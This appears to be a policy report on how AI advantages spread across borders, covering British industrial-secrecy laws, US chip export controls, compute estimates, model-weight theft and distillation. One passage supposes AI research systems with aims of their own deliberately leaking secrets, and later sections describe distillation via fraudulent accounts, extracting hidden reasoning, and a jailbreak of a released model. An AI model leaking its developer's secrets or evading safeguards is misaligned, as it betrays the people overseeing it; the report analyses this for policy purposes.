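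The idea behind o1 was also unusually easy to pass on, since it can be stated in one sentence and a program can check the results. R1 improved much less on software engineering, where slow tests had kept the researchers from using reinforcement learning on a large scale. An advance that depends on thousands of small adjustments, as Hanson expected most advances to, would probably take longer to spread to other companies and countries.

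### Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines

Britain spent more than a century trying to keep its industrial knowledge at home. *Artisans Abroad* (Bensimon, 2023) dates the first law against recruiting skilled workers for foreign employers to 1719, after the financier John Law had brought 200 to 300 people to France, including wives and apprentices. A 1750 Act banned the export of "tools and engines", and later Acts extended the ban to equipment for cotton, linen and other trades. During the wars with France, an artisan who emigrated could lose his nationality and property, and a recruiter faced a £500 fine and a year in prison. Parliament lifted the ban on artisans' emigration in 1824 and the ban on machinery exports in 1843.

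People and machines got past the laws the whole time they were in force. About 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers went to live in France between 1710 and 1800. One of them, John Holker, became a senior adviser to the French government and introduced two of the main British spinning machines there. Smugglers took machines across the Channel in parts or under false descriptions, and customs officers could do nothing about drawings. From 1825 the Board of Trade could license exports of machinery, and it refused only about 10% of 2,098 applications. Jeremy concluded in *Damming the Flood* (1977) that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

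But the historian J. R. Harris, whose work Bensimon draws on, denied that the laws were ineffective. French agents feared arrest, and the authorities sometimes caught workers the agents had recruited. A thousand people in ninety years is only about eleven a year. After 1815 the numbers rose to thousands, though peace and the growth of European industry would have increased them even if Parliament had kept the ban.

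Britain kept a long lead despite the leaks. Its iron technology was probably 35 years ahead of France's in 1817, when the French engineer Georges Dufaud toured the largest ironworks in Britain. He saw every stage of production, but he still needed Welsh puddlers, the men who refined the iron in the furnace. About fifty British workers joined his company from 1820 on, the first while the ban was still in force. Dufaud later testified that his French workers were less practised and wasted so much fuel and iron that they cost him more than the British workers, despite their lower pay. The skill itself spread slowly, so it is hard to say how much of Britain's lead came from its laws.

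The ban on artisans also discouraged emigrants from coming home, as William Huskisson, the president of the Board of Trade, told Parliament in 1824. China's newest rules could have a similar effect. Since September 2026, citizens who return after illegal acts abroad that harm national security can face an exit ban of six months to three years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). An analyst quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) warned that officials can define such offences vaguely. A Chinese researcher in California who isn't sure whether the rules apply to them has a reason to stay there.

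Leaks in a ban matter more in AI than they did in iron because the leader is less far ahead. A smuggled idea that saved a French ironmaster a year would still have left Britain decades ahead, but one that saved Chinese developers a year would erase the present American lead.

### Secrecy when AI does the research

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a project run by an AI system could keep secrets better than a human organisation. People have interests of their own, which makes large organisations inefficient and trade secrets hard to protect. The parts of an AI system need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole. Such a project would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe, so it could grow large and still keep its secrets.

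AI companies are still far from replacing their researchers and engineers with AI. The number of these staff has been growing by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, according to figures in Nolan. A fairly small group of people still has the experience needed to train frontier models, and companies probably wouldn't pay them so much if AI could replace them.

METR found that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and Axios reports that some researchers expect automation to reduce their bargaining power. But for now, automation and hiring are both growing. People who direct large numbers of AI systems still learn which methods work, and they can take that knowledge to a rival.

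Bostrom's argument also assumes that the AI systems are loyal. A system with aims of its own might leak secrets deliberately.

If AI takes over the research, the gap between American companies will probably widen first. They would lose much of what they now learn by hiring from each other, while foreign companies, which rarely hire from them, would lose less. Both could still study whatever the leader chose to sell. A lead shared by several American companies could then become one company's lead without any change in the law.

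### Judging which channels matter

The following procedure applies to one advance at a time:

1. Identify what the follower lacks. It may need evidence that the advance is possible, the method, practical skill or equipment. If it lacks only equipment, knowledge channels hardly matter.
2. List the channels that carry the missing item, and note whether each one reaches domestic rivals, allies and other countries.
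3. Estimate how long each channel takes, from the leader's discovery to a working copy. Include the time the follower needs to rebuild the advance.
4. Find the fastest channel at home and the fastest one abroad. Their delays are the gaps that knowledge alone would produce. If the measured foreign gap is much longer, something else is holding the follower back, most likely chips.
5. Remove each channel in turn and see whether either gap changes. Closing a channel achieves nothing while a faster one stays open.
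6. Repeat the exercise when staff stop moving, or when they no longer know how the leading system works.

Suppose a domestic rival can learn a company's method in two months by hiring its staff, while any rival can learn it in five months by studying the product or in seven by waiting for the paper. Domestic rivals are then two months behind and foreign rivals five. Withholding the paper changes neither gap, because both groups learn the method before it would be published. If the country's companies stop hiring from each other, domestic rivals also fall five months behind, and only one company in the country is ahead of foreign rivals.

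## Restricting chips to keep computing power inside one bloc

The Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's o1 in about four months, but Huawei, the largest Chinese producer of AI chips, trails the American designer Nvidia by three to four years. Epoch AI expects that gap to continue through 2030. Because hardware spreads much more slowly than ideas, the US government has relied mainly on chip controls to protect the American lead.

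### The supply chain

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations at once. No country can make a leading one entirely by itself.

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon and Canon (Japan) for older types | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
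| Other factory equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication of the processor | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea) | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC and other companies in Taiwan | Taiwan, United States |
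| Design and sale of the accelerator | Nvidia, AMD and Google (United States) | United States |

Lithography is the hardest step to replace. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese factories have to use older machines, which need more steps per chip and produce more defects. Packaging is also concentrated, with nearly all advanced AI chips packaged in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data.

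The United States appears in every row because its law applies to foreign factories. Under the foreign direct product rule, a factory abroad needs an American licence to ship certain chips made with American technology, and all the leading factories use American equipment. But if the Netherlands or Taiwan refused to supply American companies, the United States couldn't make up for the loss, so its position depends on agreements with allies.

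The scarcest component limits output. A company with enough processors for a million accelerators, but enough memory for only 300,000, can finish only 300,000. Huawei is in roughly this position, with too little memory for its processors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, even though Huawei has stockpiled foreign memory and obtained some through smugglers. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, the figure could be around 1% in 2028. By 2030 Chinese memory makers should have made up much of the shortage, and the weaker performance of Huawei's chips would then become the main limit.

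### American rules since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export controls, restricted sales to China of chipmaking equipment and of chips above certain levels of arithmetic performance and network bandwidth. Nvidia then designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and BIS tightened the limits. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how many of each chip China bought before a rule stopped the sales. The last column converts these counts into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many operations per second.

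| Nvidia chip | Legal sales to China ended | Chips bought | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The October 2023 revision also closed a geographical gap. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that exporters now needed a licence to sell to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself was located.

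The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which BIS published in January 2025, came closest to defining a bloc. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes the rule, which covered model weights as well as chips. It sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other embargoed countries could buy none. Industry and several allies protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

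Policy on sales to China then changed several times. The administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, after which China restricted H20 imports. In January 2026 BIS began to consider H200 sales case by case. This was a large concession, because the H200 does almost seven times as much arithmetic as the H20. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and applicants must list remote users in China and seven other places.

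Chinese companies could rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing through the cloud was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed a licence. A Chinese developer therefore could not buy H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

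The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this kind of rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. About 760 H100s reach it. Linked data centres count as one.
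- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American companies.
- Chinese chip designers have fewer ways to use foreign factories.
- Most of the 2025 diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, is formally gone.

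BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change. The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

Congress may soon add to these rules. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the text and neither chamber had voted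 on it. The measures will probably become law if they stay in the defence bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

### Estimating a country's computing power

Chips reach a country's companies through legal imports, smuggling, domestic production and rental abroad. The total is

*C* = Σ *n*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ

where *n*ᵢ is the number of chips of type *i*, *p*ᵢ is the performance of one such chip relative to an H100, and *u*ᵢ is the share in working order. For example, 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at 0.77 each come to about 500,000 H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk used this method for China, without a deduction for broken chips.

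| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

According to 何, China has about 18% of the world's chips but, after adjusting for chip performance, only about 10% of its computing power.

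Rental is the least certain part of the total, because cloud providers don't disclose how much they sell to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk had a second analyst estimate the total separately, based on how much computing Chinese AI companies appear to need. That estimate was also 2.8 million, although the analyst warned that both estimates might be wrong in ways that cancel out.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first starts with the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Allowing for false allegations, and assuming that the authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, gives 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of black-market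 sellers on the Chinese side by the number of chips each one handles, which gives 700,000. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with the combined estimate raises China's total to about 3 million.

The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that roughly 75% of frontier capacity, or 15 million H100 equivalents, was in the United States. That was about 5.3 times as much as Chinese companies could use if the chips they rented abroad are counted, and 8.3 times as much if they are not.

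More recent figures are in the same range. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. That is a ratio of 7.2. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, gives a ratio of 6 for all the computing available to Chinese firms.

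China's share of the world's AI computing power depends on whether it is measured by ownership, location or use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. China's share is about 10% by location and about 14% by use, which includes rented chips. The share by use is the best guide to what Chinese developers can train this year, but the share by location is a better guide to what they could keep in a crisis, since another government can cut off access to rented chips.

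### Converting a compute ratio into time

Suppose the leader has *R* times as much computing power as the follower, and both multiply theirs by *g* every year. The follower will have the leader's present amount after *t* years, where *g*ᵗ = *R*, so

*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

If *R* is 8 and *g* is 4, the follower is 1.5 years behind.

The answer depends considerably on the choice of *g*. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the world's total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate.

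| Compute ratio | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 3.3 | *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 (end of 2025, counting rented chips) | 22 months | 17 months | 14 months |
| 6 (Rhodium Group) | 23 months | 18 months | 16 months |
| 7.2 (Epoch AI, chips sold since 2022) | 26 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| 12 (Rhodium Group, strict controls in 2027) | 33 months | 25 months | 22 months |

The middle column is the most suitable today because the ratios compare total stocks and 3.3 is the growth rate of the total. It puts China 17 to 20 months behind in computing power, but China's models are only four to eight months behind in capability. Using the formula's result as the lead in AI capability would therefore overstate that lead by a factor of two or more.

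Part of the difference comes from the knowledge that Chinese developers get from papers, products and distillation, which lets them do more with each chip. The formula also doesn't account for who uses the chips. Most AI computing power doesn't go to frontier developers, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, compared with China's total of 2.8 million. If the Chinese government could put all of the country's chips into one project, that project would have more computing power than OpenAI, despite the national ratio. This would be hard in practice, because over a third of the chips are in other countries and the rest are a mixture of types that don't work well together.

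Operations per second are also an incomplete measure of a chip. The H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 by that measure, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running a finished model because of its high memory bandwidth. A country with many H20s is therefore better at running AI systems than its total suggests, though weaker at training them. Huawei's chips may fall short of their official specifications, which would make China's total too high.

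The assumption of equal growth is the most fragile one, since export controls are meant to slow the follower's growth. A follower that multiplies its computing power by *h* a year needs ln *R* / ln *h* years to reach the leader's present level. If the ratio of American to Chinese computing power doubles from 6 to 12 in a year while the American total grows 3.3 times, China's total grows only 1.65 times. At that rate, China would need 3.6 years to reach the present American level, instead of the 1.5 years in the table.

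### Evidence that the controls hold China back

Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from people familiar with the matter, that the company expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would make six months of progress in a year and fall another six months behind American companies every year. This assumes the company's expectation is right, and a longer interval might bring a larger improvement. Even so, the expectation suggests that chips rented abroad matter more than ChinaTalk believed. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use them for large training runs, because of delays in communicating with distant data centres.

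Zhipu, now also called Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. The delay is weaker evidence for chip controls, because the rule had been in force for only a week. In the meantime, Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size. Shortages can evidently push developers to use chips more efficiently.

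Suppliers reacted quickly to the November rule. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for data centres there. Some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

Chinese data centres also show the effect of relying on domestic chips. Huawei's best-known showcase is its AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, so it doesn't measure the overall gap between China and the United States.

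### Evidence of leaks and faster Chinese chipmaking

Smuggling grew as the rules tightened. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, supplying about 10% of China's training capacity. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provided roughly a third of all computing power in China through the end of 2025. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

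Trade statistics support the large estimates. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of that mismatch arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sends it. The prices are harder to explain, because servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server and cooling, that would power about a million H100s, which is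 within Epoch AI's range but above its central estimate.

In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace several routes around chip restrictions, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much these leaks help China. With *g* at 3.3, losing all its rented chips would put China about four and a half months further behind in computing power. Losing all its smuggled chips would put it about two and a half months further behind on Epoch AI's central estimate and five on its highest. These delays wouldn't stop Chinese AI development, but each is large compared with a capability lead of four to eight months. They also cover only the immediate loss, and a developer that can't rent or smuggle more chips next year will fall further behind.

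Chinese chipmaking is expanding as well. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips in a new data centre, and that some Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. The 9,800-exaflop target equals about 5 or 10 million H100s, depending on the number format used to measure it, and either would be less than the United States already had at the end of 2025. It's hard to know how much of this investment the controls caused, since China wanted its own chip industry before 2022.

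### The arguments over controls

Anthropic and many China hawks believe that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors without human help. In Rhodium Group's account of their position, the United States has limited time to use its advantage in computing power, and selling chips to China would waste it. Anthropic has also argued for speed limits on frontier AI development because of its dangers. The United States can accept such limits only if China slows down too, and chip controls are a way to slow China without its agreement.

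Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has led the opposition to export controls on chips. He and his allies expect AI to improve gradually, with no point at which the leader pulls away for good. In their view, controls give Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed domestic market and speed the growth of the industry that will eventually replace Nvidia. They argue that sales would earn money for American research and keep China dependent on a supplier that the United States could later cut off.

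The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, replies that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. Controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips Huawei can make, so extra orders would not lead it to make many more. IFP also expects the Chinese government to reserve part of the market for Huawei whatever the United States sells. China's own restrictions on the H20 support this. But Chinese companies rented about a million H100 equivalents abroad, so they still want American chips when their government doesn't block them.

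Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Rhodium Group likewise concludes that any coherent policy, including one that sells China more computing, must first stop smuggling and unregulated rental. Otherwise China would have no reason to accept the conditions attached to a legal sale.

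Restricting chips can also provoke retaliation. China dominates the supply of rare earths, gallium and germanium, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes a November 2025 bargain in which China eased its controls on these materials and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to more Chinese-owned companies. China can therefore already make the United States weaken a control. But China would suffer more than the United States in a wider conflict over chips. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruption in the semiconductor supply.

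Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much depends on the effect of controls on Chinese production. They give the following ratios of American to Chinese computing power in 2030:

| Policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| China rents from American cloud companies under regulation | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls on chips, smuggling and rental | 17 | 5 |

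Strict controls give the United States a larger advantage in both columns. At a growth rate of 3.3, they add about 12 months if Chinese production grows slowly and five months if it grows quickly. But this comparison assumes that the policy doesn't affect Chinese production. If strict controls cause production to grow quickly, and regulated rental would keep it slow, the ratio is 5 under either policy and strict controls add no advantage by 2030.

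Equipment and memory will limit China's chip output until at least 2028, according to Epoch AI. Export controls shift sales from Nvidia to Chinese chipmakers, but the extra sales can't remove those limits quickly. The case for controls is therefore strong for someone who expects a takeoff within two years. It is much weaker for someone who expects one in the 2030s, because the controls might have given China a larger chip industry by then.

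### When chip controls would confine a takeoff

Chip controls can confine a takeoff to one bloc only if the takeoff finishes before the other bloc catches up. If China is 20 months behind in computing power and the takeoff lasts a year, American companies could finish it before China has the computing power they started with. If the takeoff lasts five years, China reaches each level of computing power 20 months later and goes through most of the takeoff itself in that time. The controls would then only have delayed China, though a delay can still decide who gets a dangerous capability first.

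Chip restrictions also work only if computing power limits progress. This is plausible if AI systems do most of the research, because they need chips both to run and to test their ideas. A country with seven times as many chips could run roughly seven times as many AI researchers. If progress depends instead on a few insights that work on modest hardware, China already has enough chips to use them. Running a finished American system would also take far less computing power than developing one, so chip controls can't confine a takeoff if rivals can steal or copy the models.

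Controls that begin during a fast takeoff would have little time to work. When total computing power grows 3.3 times a year, about 70% of it comes from chips less than a year old. A complete halt in China's supply would raise a ratio of 7.2 to about 24 after a year, but only to about 10 after three months. No American rule can disable the chips that are already in China.

The restrictions work only as long as all the supplier countries keep to them. If the Netherlands sold China its best lithography machines, Chinese factories would need years to install them and learn to use them. South Korean memory chips would help Huawei much sooner, because it is short of memory now. A war over Taiwan would cut the supply of new chips to both sides. The United States would keep its larger stock of chips but lose the growth that widens its lead.

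Chip controls don't favour one American company over another. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power. These companies rent much of it to other developers. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. The controls therefore favour a national lead over a single company's lead as long as these suppliers keep selling to several developers. If one developer bought most of the new chips, or a cloud company kept them for its own models, the same controls would protect that company's lead from foreign competitors.

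## Restricting access to models and preventing their theft or copying

A finished model can cross a border in three ways: foreign customers can use it over the internet, a thief can copy its weights, and a rival developer can distil it.

| Route | What the foreign party gets | Main countermeasure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by customers | Answers, until the developer cuts off access | Blocking countries or checking users' identities | Lost sales |
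| Theft of weights | The whole model, permanently | Isolating the weights and limiting who can reach them | Slower research and expensive facilities |
| Distillation | An imitation of some of the model's abilities | Closing fraudulent accounts and hiding the model's reasoning | A worse product for honest users |

### Theft of model weights

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the best-known study of how to protect model weights from theft. A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief then needs only chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the weights may reveal.

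RAND identified 38 methods of attack, including hacking, bribery, planting a spy among job applicants and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight are probably beyond criminals and lone hackers but feasible for well-resourced states. RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

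| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the weights are a top priority |

RAND's researchers don't expect a company to reach SL5 without government help, and their follow-up for IFP proposes a national sprint towards it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* likewise argues that companies can't protect their internal models alone. States develop attack methods that outsiders may not discover for years, so a company doesn't know everything it has to defend against. But government help doesn't guarantee security, since RAND's examples of badly breached organisations include several US intelligence agencies.

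Reaching SL5 would also take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses on the slowest requirements, such as building facilities and buying hardware, because companies can't add them at short notice. To have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, companies would have to start now. If a takeoff begins sooner, the leading models will probably be in data centres that a determined state can break into.

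A company can make model weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. This is practical because frontier models take up terabytes, while the answers customers receive are mostly short pieces of text. A thief could send 2 terabytes of weights over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. A large commercial service might need a higher limit, and no limit on traffic stops someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

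Stricter security slows a company's own work because researchers lose time when they can't read the weights directly. A company also can't fully isolate a model that customers use around the clock. Excluding foreign staff would hinder the company's work even more. Rozenshtein (2026) warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that an export control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the government's security concerns and make it hard to recruit others.

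A theft would immediately close the gap between the United States and its foreign rivals, but not necessarily for long. If China stole the best American model and then advanced half as fast as American companies, it would be six months behind after a year. It would also have fewer chips to run the stolen model on. In a takeoff that lasted only a few months, however, the United States might not have time to rebuild its lead.

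Protecting a model's weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation. Keeping it secret would mean restricting what staff tell one another and where they work next, which would also hold back domestic rivals.

### Distillation

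To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, records the answers and trains another model to give the same ones. In the simplest version, training minimises

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is a prompt, *y*ᵢ is the stronger model's answer and *p* is the probability that the new model gives that answer. The new model learns more if the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, which is why developers try to hide it.

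In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, according to Just Security. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to look like a busy customer's. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) at $25 per million tokens, they would have cost about $800,000, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

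The US government began to respond in April. On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill that, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, would create a public list of companies responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them. The next day Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, promised in a memo to share information about distillation attempts with American companies and help them coordinate their defences, Security Management reports.

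Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's Fable. Kratsios distinguished between ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper models, and "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which would stop suppliers from providing a company with American technology without a licence. But the public could use Fable 5 for less than four days in June and then not again until July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Moonshot therefore had little time to base the whole model on Fable's answers, though it might have used them to refine K3.

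*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. American companies had done more. Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, a way to extract the model's reasoning, and separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's blocks, together with the new chip rule, were delaying DeepSeek's and Zhipu's flagship models.

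Defences against distillation can also affect honest users. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it redirected suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, without telling users. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that AI researchers objected, and that Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release.

Even successful distillation leaves a rival behind the leader, because the rival can't start copying a model until it has access to it. If the leader keeps a model in-house for four months, and the rival then needs two months to collect answers and train on them, the rival gets the copied abilities six months after the leader. Withholding a model from foreign customers extends this delay, so it hinders distillation as well as restricting use.

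### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find flaws in their own software.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes this as the first export control on specific AI models. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, because American law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country. Anthropic's own foreign employees were included, according to its *Statement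 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

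In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's summary in Rinehart's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government would get earlier access to important new models and computing power for its own tests. Anthropic also trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier blocked the technique that had worried officials over 99% of the time, but it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless.

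### Conflicting accounts of what prompted the order

The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that researchers at Amazon had found. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a scheduled call with the White House about something else, and that officials referred him to Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon called officials that night to share its findings, and that at least five other companies also called. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said there had been no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

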